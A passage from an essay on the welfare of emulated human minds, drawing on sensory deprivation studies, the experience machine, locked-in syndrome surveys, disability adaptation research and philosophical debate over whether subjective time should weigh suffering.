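Hebb also raised rats at home as pets. According to *The influence of Cajal and Lorente de Nó*, they learned mazes better as adults, and his results led to decades of research on "enriched" housing. An enriched cage might contain tunnels, nesting material, a running wheel and other animals. A 2022 meta-analysis of more than 200 studies found that rodents in standard laboratory cages became more seriously ill and died sooner than those in better-equipped cages. Most of these studies added several improvements at once, so they cannot show which one helped.

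Rebecca Meagher and Georgia Mason offered a range of objects to 29 mink. Mink from bare cages showed more interest in all of them than mink from enriched cages, even in things that mink normally avoid. Meagher and Mason interpreted this as boredom, because fearful or apathetic animals should have held back. Myers and colleagues found that isolated soldiers were similarly keen to hear something meaningful, but that meaningless noise annoyed them more than it annoyed men who weren't isolated.

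In 1973 Justin Joffe and his colleagues raised rats in cages with levers that delivered food and water and controlled the lights. A second group lived in identical cages and received the same food, water and lighting at the same times, but their levers did nothing. The rats with working levers later showed less fear in an unfamiliar open space. Letting an emulation set its own lighting and weather could therefore benefit it, even if the operator would have chosen the same settings.

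### A world with only sight and sound

Sandberg and Bostrom had thought that virtual worlds of sight and sound might be enough for testing. Sandberg later suggested that emulations might be bored in them, as Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports.

Suppose an emulated librarian wakes in such a world. She can see and hear normally, so there is little reason to expect the visions reported by the McGill students, whose masks kept them from seeing shapes. But she cannot smell, and she has no sense of taste or touch either. In clinical studies, about a third of people who have lost their sense of smell show signs of depression, though this figure may be too high because people who are coping well are less likely to visit a clinic. Adding a constant hum or glow to make the world seem less empty would probably not help her, if Zubek's comparison of darkness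 with unvarying light applies.

For a one-hour test, this may not matter much. If she agreed to it beforehand and can end it, her situation is more like a flotation session than imprisonment. The greater danger is the time between tests. An experimenter who goes home for the weekend and leaves the program running has put her in solitary confinement, and a high speed factor would make the weekend much longer for her. The experimenter could pause the program or make sure she has someone to talk to.

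Over months, she would probably do better in a crude world with friends and a library that people used than in a beautiful, empty one. No experiment has compared the two directly. But the Mars-500 crew lived in cramped modules for 17 months, while many people could not stand a few days alone in a comfortable cubicle.

Her makers would then have to find her some company. Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Do No Harm Policy for Minds in Other Substrates*, doubt that human minds could be happy for long without other minds. But simulated companions good enough to satisfy her might be conscious too, and could suffer from how she treated them or from boredom while she was away. Ziesche and Yampolskiy propose giving her an extra sense that detects signs of suffering in the characters she meets, though they admit it would miss harm that she did not cause. Calls from people outside would avoid the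 problem, as would the company of other emulations who had agreed to live there, as long as they too had decent lives.

### The experience machine

Even with good company and useful work, some people would say that the librarian was missing something because her world was not real. The best-known argument for this comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagines a machine that stimulates the brain to give a person any experiences they like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. The person floats in a tank and believes it is all really happening. The argument runs as follows:

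1. If only experiences matter to how well a life goes, a life with better experiences is better for the person who lives it.
2. The machine would provide better experiences than ordinary life.
3. So, if only experiences matter, a person would be better off plugging in for life.
4. But a person would not be better off plugging in.
5. Therefore, something besides experience matters.

Nozick supports the fourth step by asking whether the reader would plug into the machine, expecting the answer to be no. He suggests that people want to do things, not just feel as if they are doing them. He adds that they want to be a certain kind of person, and that someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. His third reason is that the machine limits people to a world other people have made. Duty to others cannot be the reason for refusing, because he allows everyone else to plug in too.

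In a survey by the philosopher Dan Weijers, 84 per cent of students rejected the machine. But they may have done so because they didn't want a drastic change, or because they doubted that the machine would work.

Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the story. He told students to imagine they were already in a machine and asked whether they would leave. He found that 46 per cent chose to stay when he said nothing about their real lives, 87 per cent when he said they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and half when he said they were really rich artists in Monaco. Weijers then asked what would be best for a stranger who already spent much of his time in a machine, and slightly more than half chose the machine.

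Attachment to one's present life therefore explains many of the refusals. It does not clearly explain why about half of De Brigard's students would leave a life they knew for one they knew nothing about. Some may have valued reality for its own sake or simply been curious. Each of his groups had only about two dozen students.

Surveys cannot settle the argument, because they measure what people want. Someone who thinks only experience matters can reply that people sometimes want things that do nothing for them. Likewise, if the emulated librarian refuses to leave her virtual world, she may just be used to it.

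### Chalmers's defence of virtual life

David Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that life in a good virtual world can be as meaningful as ordinary life. People there can make their own choices, meet other real people and know where they are, whereas Nozick's experience machine runs a script for a lone user who does not know they are in it.

He also argues that virtual objects are real. A virtual chair is a data structure in a computer that affects other data and the people who use the chair. A conversation in a virtual café is a real conversation. He accepts that a virtual kitten is not a real kitten, since kittens are living animals.

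Neil McDonnell and Nathan Wildman argue instead that virtual objects are more like props in a game of make-believe, so nobody really slays a virtual dragon. But this need not make the librarian's life worse. People can form a real friendship over a game of make-believe, and beating a strong opponent at chess is an achievement even though the pieces are only props.

Chalmers's defense of virtual worlds does not cover all of them. Most of his objections to Nozick's experience machine would also apply to a world where an emulation's only company was scripted characters, even if it could touch and smell everything there.

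### Closed, linked and deceptive worlds

The librarian's makers could give her a closed world, which she knows is simulated but from which she cannot see or contact the outside. They could give her a linked one, from which she can call her family and read the news. Or they could deceive her into thinking she never left the ordinary world. The three accounts of welfare judge these options differently.

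| World | Welfare as good feelings | Welfare as getting what she wants | Welfare as a list of goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Fine if life there feels good | Bad if she wants contact with people outside | Allows friendship and achievement inside, but cuts her off from earlier ties |
| Linked | Usually good, though news from outside may upset her | Usually the best of the three | Usually the best of the three |
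| Deceptive | Fine unless she suspects | Bad if she wants the truth or the real people | Bad even if she is content |

In a closed world with enough other emulations, the librarian could make friends, fall in love and run a library that her neighbours needed, but she would still lose her sister. If she were alone there, her life would also have the faults of solitary confinement, and it would probably be bad according to all three accounts.

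Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, considers an isolated emulation that is deceived into thinking it meets other people. He notes that someone might think such a life had no value, and he responds by imagining a whole community of emulations instead. But "no value" is too strong, because on most accounts a person deceived in this way who enjoys her mornings and is free of pain has something good in her life, even if she lacks real friends.

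The makers of an emulated person could hide from her that her world is virtual only if they made it convincing. If it had only sight and sound, she would know at once that something was wrong. Even someone who cares only about her feelings has a reason not to deceive her, because she might find out later from a software fault or a careless remark. She would then have little reason to believe anything her makers said, even if they told her they had stopped lying.

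A deception that someone has asked for is harder to judge. A dying man might want to wake in a copy of his home town, believing he had recovered. On the second account, his earlier wish counts for the deception, and his present wish to know what is going on counts against it. He cannot withdraw his consent because he does not know he gave it. The operator could tell him the truth once a year and ask again, but if he chose to go on, someone would have to erase his memory of the conversation.

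## What locked-in syndrome and disability show about adaptation

An emulated man with a generic spinal cord might be unable to move for months of subjective time while the cord adapted to his brain. He might see and hear his makers but be able to answer them only by moving his eyes. People with locked-in syndrome already live in almost this condition, and most of those who answer surveys say their lives are going fairly well, although most people would expect anyone in that state to be miserable.

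Locked-in syndrome leaves a person conscious but almost completely paralysed and unable to speak. It usually follows a stroke in the brainstem that cuts the pathways from the brain to the muscles. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, can lead more slowly to a similar state. In the classic form, people can still blink and move their eyes up and down, and they use these movements to answer questions or choose letters. People with the incomplete form can also move something else, such as a finger, while those with the complete form cannot move even their eyes.

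The damage in locked-in syndrome mainly stops commands from leaving the brain, which is nearly the reverse of deafferentation, where the brain loses sensation from the body. Locked-in people usually still feel their bodies, and the sensations are often unpleasant. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 respondents reported pain, and most of the 25 had not told clinical staff.

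### A happy majority among those who answered

For *A survey on self-assessed well-being* (2011), Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues wrote in January 2008 to 168 members of a French association for people with locked-in syndrome. They asked each person to rate their life on a scale from −5, the worst period they had ever lived through, to +5, the best period they remembered from before the paralysis.

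Ninety-one people replied, and the researchers analysed the 65 who answered all the main questions. Of these, 47 (72 per cent) gave ratings of 0 or above, which the researchers counted as happy. Their median rating was +3. The other 18 had a median of −4, so many of them felt their present lives were close to the worst they had known.

When the researchers considered several factors together, happier people had been locked in for longer, were less anxious and had more often recovered some speech. Unhappy people were also less satisfied with their leisure activities and with how easily they could get around. Religion, income and living with a partner made no clear difference.

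Many respondents could do more than the name of the condition suggests. Just over half had regained some speech, and 70 per cent could move a limb to some extent. All had been locked in for more than a year, and half for at least eight years. Unhappy people may also die sooner, which would make the survivors look as if they had adapted. Carers helped respondents fill in the questionnaire, and people may not want to tell a spouse or other carer that they are miserable.

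Non-response matters even more. People who returned the questionnaire but skipped the questions on well-being had more pain than those who answered them. The share of invited people who were happy could be anywhere from 28 per cent, if everyone missing from the analysis was unhappy, to 89 per cent, if they were all happy. The true figure is probably well inside that range, but we can't tell where from the survey.

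The answers about resuscitation also complicate the claims of happiness, as Bruno and colleagues accept. Only half of the happy group wanted doctors to revive them if their hearts stopped, compared with 14 per cent of the unhappy group. But someone can enjoy life and still refuse resuscitation, perhaps for fear of further brain damage.

### Later surveys

*Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) followed members of the same French association from 2007 to 2013, so some people may have taken part in both studies. Of the 30 people who rated their lives in both years, 10 gave the same rating in 2013 as in 2007, 11 gave a higher one and 9 gave a lower one. Of the 39 people who replied in 2013, 11 had developed chronic pain or come to need a new medical device, such as a breathing tube, since 2007. Their ratings were not clearly lower than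 the others'. Only two people had died, so deaths probably had little effect on these results.

ALS gives people more warning than a stroke, but not everyone gets to choose their treatment. Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues (2019), in *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life*, interviewed 19 locked-in people with ALS in their homes in Poland. Most answered by eye-tracker or blinking. Seventeen breathed through a tube in the windpipe. Many of them had received it in an emergency, seven without being told about it beforehand. All 17 said they would choose it again. Five of the 19 had clinically relevant depression, and two had a clinically significant wish for an earlier death.

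The French and Polish studies used the same scale from −5 to +5.

| Survey | People invited | Ratings analysed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruno and colleagues, 2008 | 168 | 65 | 72 per cent at 0 or above |
| Rousseau and colleagues, 2007 | 197 | 46 | Median +1.5 |
| Rousseau and colleagues, 2013 | 67 (those who replied in 2007) | 39 | Median +3 |
| Kuzma-Kozakiewicz and colleagues, 2016–17 | 103 | 19 | Median +1, with 8 people below 0 |

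The medians are all positive, but in Rousseau and colleagues' first round, at least a quarter of the people who rated their lives gave a score of −3 or lower.

Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, reviewed 13 studies and concluded that most showed reasonable well-being. But in the studies that recorded thoughts of suicide or euthanasia, between 27 and 68 per cent of people reported them. Samples are often tiny because the condition is so rare. Svernling, Törnbom and colleagues (2019), in *Locked-in syndrome in Sweden, an explorative study of persons who underwent rehabilitation*, searched eight years of a national register and found ten people, four of whom gave interviews.

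### People who cannot answer

These surveys leave out people with the complete form, who cannot reply. Séguin, Maby and colleagues (2024), in *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI*, note that doctors may be unable to tell that they are conscious.

A 2017 paper by a team including Ujwal Chaudhary and Niels Birbaumer has been retracted and no longer counts as evidence. It reported that four people who seemed to be completely locked in had answered yes-or-no questions through a cap that measured blood flow in the brain, and had repeatedly answered yes when asked whether they were happy. Before the retraction, PLOS Biology (2019), the journal that published the paper, warned that the data and conclusions might be unreliable. *Scientific Misconduct*, a statement by the German Research Foundation (DFG), reported three misrepresentations in this paper and a later one. The foundation had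 examined how the researchers handled their data, not whether such patients can communicate. Birbaumer sued, and DFG (2022) announced a settlement that ended the sanctions against him early. No court ruled on the facts, and both sides kept to their positions.

Several of the same researchers then tried electrodes inside the brain. *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022) describes a man in his thirties with ALS who had lost reliable control of his eyes. For nearly three months after the operation, the researchers could not get a usable answer from him. They then played him a tone whose pitch followed the firing of a few of his neurons. He learned to raise the pitch for yes and lower it for no while a synthetic voice read out letters. He produced intelligible messages on 44 of the 107 days he tried, at about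 one character a minute.

He asked for his head to be raised when visitors came, for loud music, for goulash soup through his feeding tube and for a beer. He asked his four-year-old son to watch a Disney film with him. He spelled out that his biggest wish was to have a new bed and to come along to a barbecue the next day. These messages show that he still wanted things and loved people. We can't tell from them how he would rate his life, and other people in his condition may feel differently.

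Implants have worked much better for people who are less completely paralysed. Nature Asia describes a man with ALS who used one at home for more than 3,800 hours and communicated more than 183,000 sentences. But Melby, Asok Kumar and colleagues (2026) say in *Clinical evaluation of communication brain computer interfaces in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* that no such device is yet in large-scale clinical use.

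Communicating with an emulation would be easier than communicating with a locked-in patient, because its makers could read its motor commands directly from the model. They should give it a way to answer before running it for any length of time. Otherwise they could create a completely locked-in person and learn nothing about how that person feels.

### The disability paradox and the lottery winners

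Outsiders misjudge less extreme disabilities too. In 1999, Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger published interviews with 153 disabled people in the United States. Just over 54 per cent of those with serious and persistent disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent, although an observer might have expected most of them to be miserable. Albrecht and Devlieger called this the disability paradox. Many of the contented people said they had found a new purpose or balance in their lives. Those who were doing badly, nearly half the group, often spoke of pain, exhaustion and loss of control over their bodies. People who cite the study tend to leave them out.

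A common explanation is hedonic adaptation, the return of happiness towards its earlier level after a lasting change. In the most famous study of it, published in 1978, Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents and a comparison group of 22. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.0 on average, the comparison group at 3.8 and the paralysed group at just under 3.0.

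The accident victims in this study were clearly less happy than the comparison group, though happier than many people would guess. Their accidents had happened within the previous year, and the researchers interviewed each person once, so they could not measure whether anyone's happiness had recovered. People still often cite the study as proof that paralysis makes no lasting difference.

Following the same people before and after they become disabled is a better test. Richard Lucas did this in 2007 with two large surveys that question the same households every year, one in Germany and one in Britain. He followed 679 Germans for an average of about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled, and 272 Britons for a shorter time. Life satisfaction fell by 0.4 to 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the survey and the severity of the disability, and recovered very little.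 If satisfaction follows a bell curve, the larger drop would take someone from the middle of the population to about the bottom tenth.

Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee analysed the British survey with a different method in 2008 and found more recovery, about half of the initial loss for moderate disability and about 30 per cent for severe disability. Neither result shows a full return to normal.

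Lucas's findings are compatible with the locked-in surveys, because a person can think their life is good and still have been happier before their stroke. Yearly interviews might also miss a fast recovery during the first few months, when the shock is greatest.

### Why outsiders and patients disagree

Some of the adaptation is real. In 2005, Jason Riis and his colleagues gave handheld computers to 49 people on dialysis for kidney failure and 49 healthy people. The devices prompted them several times a day for a week to record how they felt at that moment. The two groups reported similar moods, although healthy people had expected dialysis to make them much unhappier. Changed expectations are unlikely to fully explain this result, because people reporting how they feel at the moment are less likely to compare their lives with what they had hoped for.

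Outsiders are also bad at predicting what life with locked-in syndrome is like. They tend to picture the stroke and the losses it causes rather than an ordinary day years later. Even living with the person does not fully correct this. In the Polish study, carers significantly overestimated how depressed the patients were. They also rated the patients' quality of life lower than the patients did, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

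People's standards change as well, which researchers call response shift. Rousseau and colleagues distinguish three kinds. In recalibration, a person uses the scale differently, so that an evening he would once have rated 5 is now a 7. In reprioritisation, he cares less about sport and more about conversation. In reconceptualisation, he changes his idea of a good life, and perhaps no longer thinks it requires independence. Only recalibration makes his answer misleading about how he feels. A man who now cares more about conversation, and has plenty of it, may really be better off.

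The Polish study suggests how much this can matter. On the scale anchored to their own best and worst times, 11 of the 19 people rated their lives positively. On a second questionnaire, 17 of the 19 had satisfactory scores. That one let them choose the five areas of life that mattered most to them, so they could leave out walking. The questionnaires differ in other ways too, so the comparison is imperfect, but a researcher using only the second would have formed a much more positive view of these people's lives.

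Memory can instead lower the ratings. Brickman's accident victims remembered their past as happier than the comparison group remembered theirs. If locked-in people do the same, they set their +5 unrealistically high and rate their present lives lower by comparison.

It seems well supported that people adapt to severe disability and that outsiders misjudge what life with it is like. Together, these explain why outsiders are too pessimistic. Changes in the standards people use to rate their lives probably also raise their ratings, by an amount that depends on the question. We don't know how much nonresponse inflates the results, because the people whose answers would tell us did not reply.

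### Barnes and the fox's grapes

Even an accurate report of contentment might not show that a life is going well. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues in *The Minority Body* (2016) that physical disability is a "mere difference", meaning that it makes some things harder or impossible but does not by itself make a person worse off overall. She argues that much of the harm that comes with disability results from how others treat disabled people, though she accepts that a disability can be bad for a particular person. Her main evidence is testimony from disabled people, many of whom value their disabilities and would not want a cure.

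Other philosophers worry about adaptive preferences, wants that people have lowered to match what they can get. Jon Elster's example is the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Amartya Sen makes a similar point about people in lasting poverty, who may stop wanting what they have no hope of getting and then report being satisfied. The emulated man might likewise stop wanting to walk because the wish had become painful.

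This worry is most damaging to the view that welfare is getting what one wants, because on that view a person's life improves whenever he gives up a wish he cannot fulfil. It matters less if welfare is how one feels, since the relief he feels is real whatever caused it.

Barnes replies that the worry is circular, because calling a disabled woman's contentment a distortion already assumes that disability is bad for her. The same reasoning would let people in a hostile society dismiss a gay man who says he is glad to be gay. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects all such testimony, but it does not show that every contented report is sound. Individual cases still need checking, and it would help to know whether the person had a real alternative and what they chose when offered one.

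Dylan Smith and his colleagues came close to such a check in 2006. They asked people with a colostomy, in which the bowel empties into a bag, and people whose colostomy had been reversed how much of their remaining life they would give up to live without one. Those who had had the reversal would give up considerably more. The study does not show whether they had forgotten how well they coped or whether people who still had a colostomy were underrating the loss.

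Barnes's view would not excuse the makers of an emulated man for leaving him paralysed. She holds that it is usually wrong to make someone disabled without their consent, because it interferes with the life they have and forces them through a difficult change. The distinction between a person's body and the society around them also matters less for an emulation, since the same people control both. If the makers could not yet give him working legs, they could at least build him a house with doors that open when he looks at them.

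### What an emulation may lack

Kuzma-Kozakiewicz and colleagues think that adaptation to ALS takes time and strong social support. Every person they interviewed lived with a carer. An emulation might have nobody. If the scanned person is still alive, their spouse may stay with them instead of supporting the emulation.

An emulation could also have too little time to adapt. Bruno and colleagues say that well-being may take up to a year to settle after someone becomes locked in. An emulation that runs for a week will not reach that point, and one whose neural connections cannot change may never reach it. An emulation that its operators reset after each test will have to start adapting again each time.

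Most locked-in people can still feel the warmth of a bath and the weight of a hand on theirs. An emulation without those sensations would have lost much that the surveyed patients still had, so their ratings are not evidence about what its life would be like.

An emulation could also be more vulnerable than a person with locked-in syndrome. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) calls a person extremely vulnerable if they lack something they need to flourish and can get it from only one other party, who is free to refuse. A locked-in patient depends on others for almost everything, but usually on several people, and has legal protection. A single operator might control an emulation's body, its surroundings and its contact with everyone else.

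That operator might also be able to make the emulation content with paralysis by editing its brain model. Barnes's defence of disabled people's testimony would not cover the emulation's report that it was content. She argues that outsiders have no good reason to suspect that disabled people's testimony is distorted, but the editing would give them a reason to suspect the emulation's.

In some respects an emulation would be better off than the patients. It need not have bedsores or chest infections, and its makers might be able to repair its body, whereas doctors cannot yet repair a damaged brainstem. But the prospect of repair could slow its adaptation. In a 2009 study, Smith and his colleagues followed people who had just received colostomies. Those who expected to keep them for life grew more satisfied over six months, while those who expected a reversal did not. An emulation whose makers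 keep promising it a better body might likewise wait for that body instead of adapting to the one it has.

### What its own report should count for

If a newly woken emulation says that it is suffering, its makers should believe it. Research on adaptation gives no reason to think early distress is unreal, but it does suggest that the emulation may be a poor judge of how it will feel in a year. Similarly, when people who have just become locked in ask to die, Bruno and colleagues want doctors to take the request seriously, but also to tell these patients that they have a good chance of a happy life and to propose waiting until their well-being has settled.

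The makers of an emulation have less justification than doctors for asking for patience, because doctors did not cause their patient's stroke and cannot undo it. If a team has started an emulation with a bad body and could stop the emulation or repair the body, asking the emulation to wait and see prolongs harm that the team is causing. The team would need to get the emulation's agreement to wait and set a date to ask again.

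An early report of contentment deserves less trust than an early complaint. The emulation may be relieved to have woken up, may not have noticed what is missing, or may keep its distress from the people it depends on, as most of the French patients in pain did. It would help to have someone with no power over the emulation ask it specific questions, and to compare its answers with its neural activity.

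After a year or more, an emulation's report about its own life should count for much more. If it has had company and honest information, and still says in detail that its life is good, an outsider who finds its body pitiful has little reason to contradict it. Its makers should still offer it the better body. Some emulations might refuse, as some disabled people would refuse a cure, and their refusal would be far better evidence that their lives are good than contentment from someone who had never had the choice.

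Makers who expect emulated minds to adapt are relying on a process that is only partial even in people who have families and years to adjust. Those who do adapt must first live through the months before it happens, which also count toward their welfare. Providing a good simulated body instead would add almost nothing to the computation needed to run the brain.

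## Running faster or slower than real time

Speed is expensive, unlike a good simulated body, because running the same emulated brain twice as fast takes roughly twice the hardware. An operator with a small budget might therefore run an emulation slowly, while one who wanted quick results might run it very fast. Sandberg and Bostrom count an emulation as successful even if it runs at a different speed from the original, so neither choice would make it less faithful.

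Subjective time, the amount of brain activity emulated, equals clock time multiplied by the speed factor, k. At k = 1, the emulation runs in real time.

| Speed factor (k) | Subjective time in one clock hour | Clock time for one subjective day | Subjective length of a 0.2-second network delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.6 seconds | About 2.7 years | 0.0002 seconds |
| 1 | 1 hour | 1 day | 0.2 seconds |
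| 10 | 10 hours | 2.4 hours | 2 seconds |
| 1,000 | About 42 days | 86 seconds | 200 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | About 114 years | 0.09 seconds | 2.3 days |

Felt duration is how long an experience seems to the person having it, and it can change while k stays the same. In one experiment, people judged that a two-second light flickering four times a second lasted as long as a steady light shown for 2.7 seconds, although their brains had not sped up by a third. Similarly, a dull afternoon can seem very long to an emulation running at k = 1.

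### The principle of subjective time

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014) describes an emulation that runs a thousand times faster than the original brain and watches someone drop a coffee mug. The emulation finishes the morning newspaper and sends a few emails while the mug falls. A mug takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table, so to the emulation the fall would seem to last nearly seven minutes.

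They distinguish this from a distorted sense of time. A stimulant may make a person's thoughts race, so that more time seems to have passed, but it probably doesn't speed up the brain's basic operations much. The emulation's brain, by contrast, actually carries out seven minutes of activity.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask who should get help first if a fast AI and a human are both in pain. They propose the Principle of Subjective Rate of Time: when the length of an experience matters in itself, its subjective duration counts. On this principle, the fast AI has the more urgent claim to help, because each second of delay adds more subjective time in pain for it than for the human. They say they are stating the principle without arguing for it.

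Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, use the same idea to estimate how much good or bad experience a digital mind could have. Computer chips switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, so Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds with human-like abilities to think at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware. Such a mind could live thousands of subjective years in a calendar year and, if each contained as much well-being as an ordinary year, gain thousands of years' worth of well-being. It could also spend money to run faster and so buy far more subjective time than a rich human can.

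Mogensen, Saad and Butlin (2024), in *Digital Minds*, write that a digital mind might fit many lifetimes of experience into a few hours. It would have to run around a million times faster than real time to do this. At 1,000 times real time, a single life of 80 years would still take 29 days.

Fast chips alone do not make these speeds practical for a faithful emulation, which has to compute the activity of every neuron. The ethical case has a more serious gap. Shulman and Bostrom's argument depends on subjective time being the right measure of well-being, and they cite Bostrom and Yudkowsky for this, but that work did not argue for it.

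### Mogensen's argument

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen thinks the principle is much less secure than it seems. Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), concentrates on pain and asks whether a pain that feels longer is worse for that reason alone, if its intensity and its length by the clock stay the same. His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A false belief about how long a pain lasted does not make it better or worse.
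2. So if felt duration matters, some feature of the experience itself must make time seem longer, and that feature must matter.
3. The most plausible candidates are the speed of a person's thoughts compared with outside events, and the number of separate moments, or frames, that make up the experience.
4. Neither of these makes a pain worse in itself.
5. So there is no good reason to think that felt duration matters in itself.

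For the first step, Mogensen imagines a woman who is in pain for six minutes but always believes the pain lasted five. Her mistake does not make her any better off.

The first candidate in step three comes from the philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips, who wanted to explain why time seems to slow down in emergencies. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, though it took a few seconds. On their account, the student's thoughts sped up, so the outside world seemed slow by comparison. Mogensen finds this plausible, but he doesn't see why a pain should be worse merely because the person's thoughts move faster relative to the outside world. Racing thoughts could make pain more intense, for example by allowing more dread, but then the pain would be worse because of its intensity.

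Emulations make his point easier to see. Suppose an emulation with toothache runs at k = 1,000 in a virtual room that runs at the same speed. When it looks at a real street through a camera, its thoughts are a thousand times faster than the events there, so time should seem drawn out. When it looks back at the room, time should seem normal again. It would be very strange if the toothache became a thousand times worse whenever the emulation looked at the street.

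According to the second candidate, conscious experience consists of discrete frames, like a film, and an event feels longer if it fills more of them. There is some evidence for frames. People sometimes see a spinning disc turn backwards under steady light, as wheels do in films when each frame shows the spokes just short of their last position. Other researchers are not convinced that experience is divided this way.

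Even if experience is made up of discrete frames, Mogensen asks why the number of frames should matter. A mind with continuous experience would have no frames to count. If all its experience counted as one frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse for it than one second, which is absurd.

He considers two ways to defend the idea. One is that more frames per second might reveal brief peaks of pain that slower perception would average out. If a very intense pain is more than twice as bad as a pain half as intense, these peaks would make the whole experience worse. But this would not apply to a steady ache, which has no peaks.

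The other explanation is that people may be unconscious for tiny gaps between frames. If time seems slow because the frames are packed more closely together, pain fills more of each second. Suppose each conscious moment lasts x milliseconds and each gap lasts y. Closing all the gaps would multiply the pain by at most 1 + y/x, which is two if moments and gaps are equally long. For pain to become a thousand times worse in this way, people would have to be conscious for only a thousandth of their waking lives. Mogensen also points out that the explanation relies on clock time after all, because the pain is worse only because it fills more of each second.

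The gaps help even less with an emulation. Speeding up a whole brain model would shorten the conscious moments and the gaps by the same factor, so pain would still fill the same share of each second.

### Simone's simulated lives

Many people reject Mogensen's conclusion because of a thought experiment about simulations, which he discusses at length. In it, tiny probes record everything that happens in the nervous system of a woman called Simone, from birth to death. Engineers use the recordings to run several digital copies of her life. One run finishes in under an hour and another takes decades, but every copy has the same experiences in the same order, and none can tell how fast it is running.

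These lives seem to contain equal amounts of pleasure and pain. If they do, clock time can't be the right measure, because it differs hugely between them. Mogensen accepts this inference but denies that the amounts are equal, and he answers two arguments that they are.

The first argument is that Simone's copies cannot tell their experiences apart, and experiences that nobody can tell apart are equally good or bad. Mogensen replies that comparing two experiences requires pairing up their moments. If we pair them by clock time, the copies' experiences are easy to tell apart, since ten minutes after the start one copy is a baby and another is an adult. Pairing them by subjective time makes the experiences indistinguishable, but choosing that pairing assumes that subjective time is what matters.

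Mogensen gives a counterexample to the view that two experiences are equally good or bad if their moments can be paired so that each matches its partner. In one case, a mind with almost no memory feels a steady pain for one second and then ceases to exist. In the other, it feels the same pain for two seconds before ceasing to exist. If each time t in the first case is paired with 2t in the second, every moment matches, yet the second case is surely worse.

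The second argument is that every copy carries out the same computation. Standard theories of computation describe the order of the steps but not how long they take, so the time taken might seem irrelevant to the resulting mind. Mogensen thinks the omission of time from these theories doesn't show that it is irrelevant to minds. Critics have long complained that such models leave out time, and defenders of computational theories usually reply by adding it.

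### What a defender can say

Mogensen's five steps are about felt duration, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle is about the rate of subjective time, which they distinguish from a person's impression of it. A defender of the principle can therefore agree with Mogensen about the student in the car and still hold that the amount of brain activity that makes up a pain determines how long it lasts in the sense that matters. Mogensen's discussion of Simone is the part of his paper that bears on this view.

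The defender can answer the two-second pain in the same way. If the mind were an emulation running at k = 1 both times, the longer pain would involve twice as much brain activity, so it would be worse on either view. But if the longer pain were the shorter one run at half speed, it would not obviously be worse. The example seems decisive because in every pain anyone has had, more clock time has meant more brain activity. *The Subject in Subjective Time* similarly argues that adding up moments of clock time explains ordinary judgements well but fails when clock time and subjective time differ.

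A commenter on *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen's summary of his paper, offers another reply. A processor works in ticks, and slowing it down lengthens the wait between ticks without slowing the signals that move through it. The commenter thinks these waits matter no more than a period of unconsciousness.

Suppose two computers run the same painful experience at k = 0.5. One runs steadily at half speed, while the other alternates between a millisecond at full speed and a millisecond idle. If the amount of suffering depends on clock time, we have to decide whether the idle milliseconds contain pain. If they do, the emulation suffers while nothing is happening in its brain. If they don't, the second emulation suffers half as much as the first, even though both go through identical brain states and the first computer also waits between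 ticks. Mogensen could say that an experience continues between updates, as a picture stays on a screen. But a computer also holds an emulation's state in memory during a year-long pause, and it is hard to believe that the emulation goes on hurting all year.

However, the defender should measure pain by how far the simulated brain has moved through its own course of activity, not by the number of steps the computer takes. A programmer who updated the model's neurons twenty thousand times per simulated second instead of ten thousand would not double the pain.

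Jason Schukraft, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, offers a weaker defence. He argued that people care about how intense a pain feels, not about the strength of the electric shock that caused it, so they should also care about how long the pain seems to last. Mogensen replies that the shock's strength corresponds to the shock's duration, not the pain's, and that a clock can measure how long the pain lasted too.

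Neither side has proved its case. Mogensen shows that the usual argument from what Simone's copies can notice does not establish that they fare equally well. But his test for felt duration can also be used against clock time, because it is hard to see why longer gaps between a processor's ticks should matter to someone who has the same experiences either way. For emulations, subjective time seems the more plausible measure.

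### Flicker fusion in animals

Some animals may already experience time at different speeds. A light that flickers fast enough looks steady, and the frequency at which this happens is called the critical flicker-fusion frequency. It is about 60 flashes a second for humans and 15 for the leatherback turtle. Mogensen gives 146 for the pied flycatcher, a small bird, and 200 to 350 for honeybees, dragonflies and flies.

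A second might seem to last more than twice as long to a flycatcher as to a person, which could affect how people compare animals' suffering. Rethink Priorities' *The Subjective Experience of Time* concludes that, other things being equal, songbirds and honeybees in pain probably suffer more per second than animals with slower experience.

Seeing fast is not the same as experiencing more time. In Rethink Priorities' *Does Critical Flicker-Fusion Frequency Track the Subjective Experience of Time?*, Schukraft estimated about a 40 per cent chance that flicker fusion even roughly tracks subjective experience of time. The limited experimental evidence suggests that flicker fusion does not track differences in how long animals or people judge things to last. Evolution can also explain differences in flicker fusion without bringing in felt time, since a bird that catches insects in flight needs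 quick eyes.

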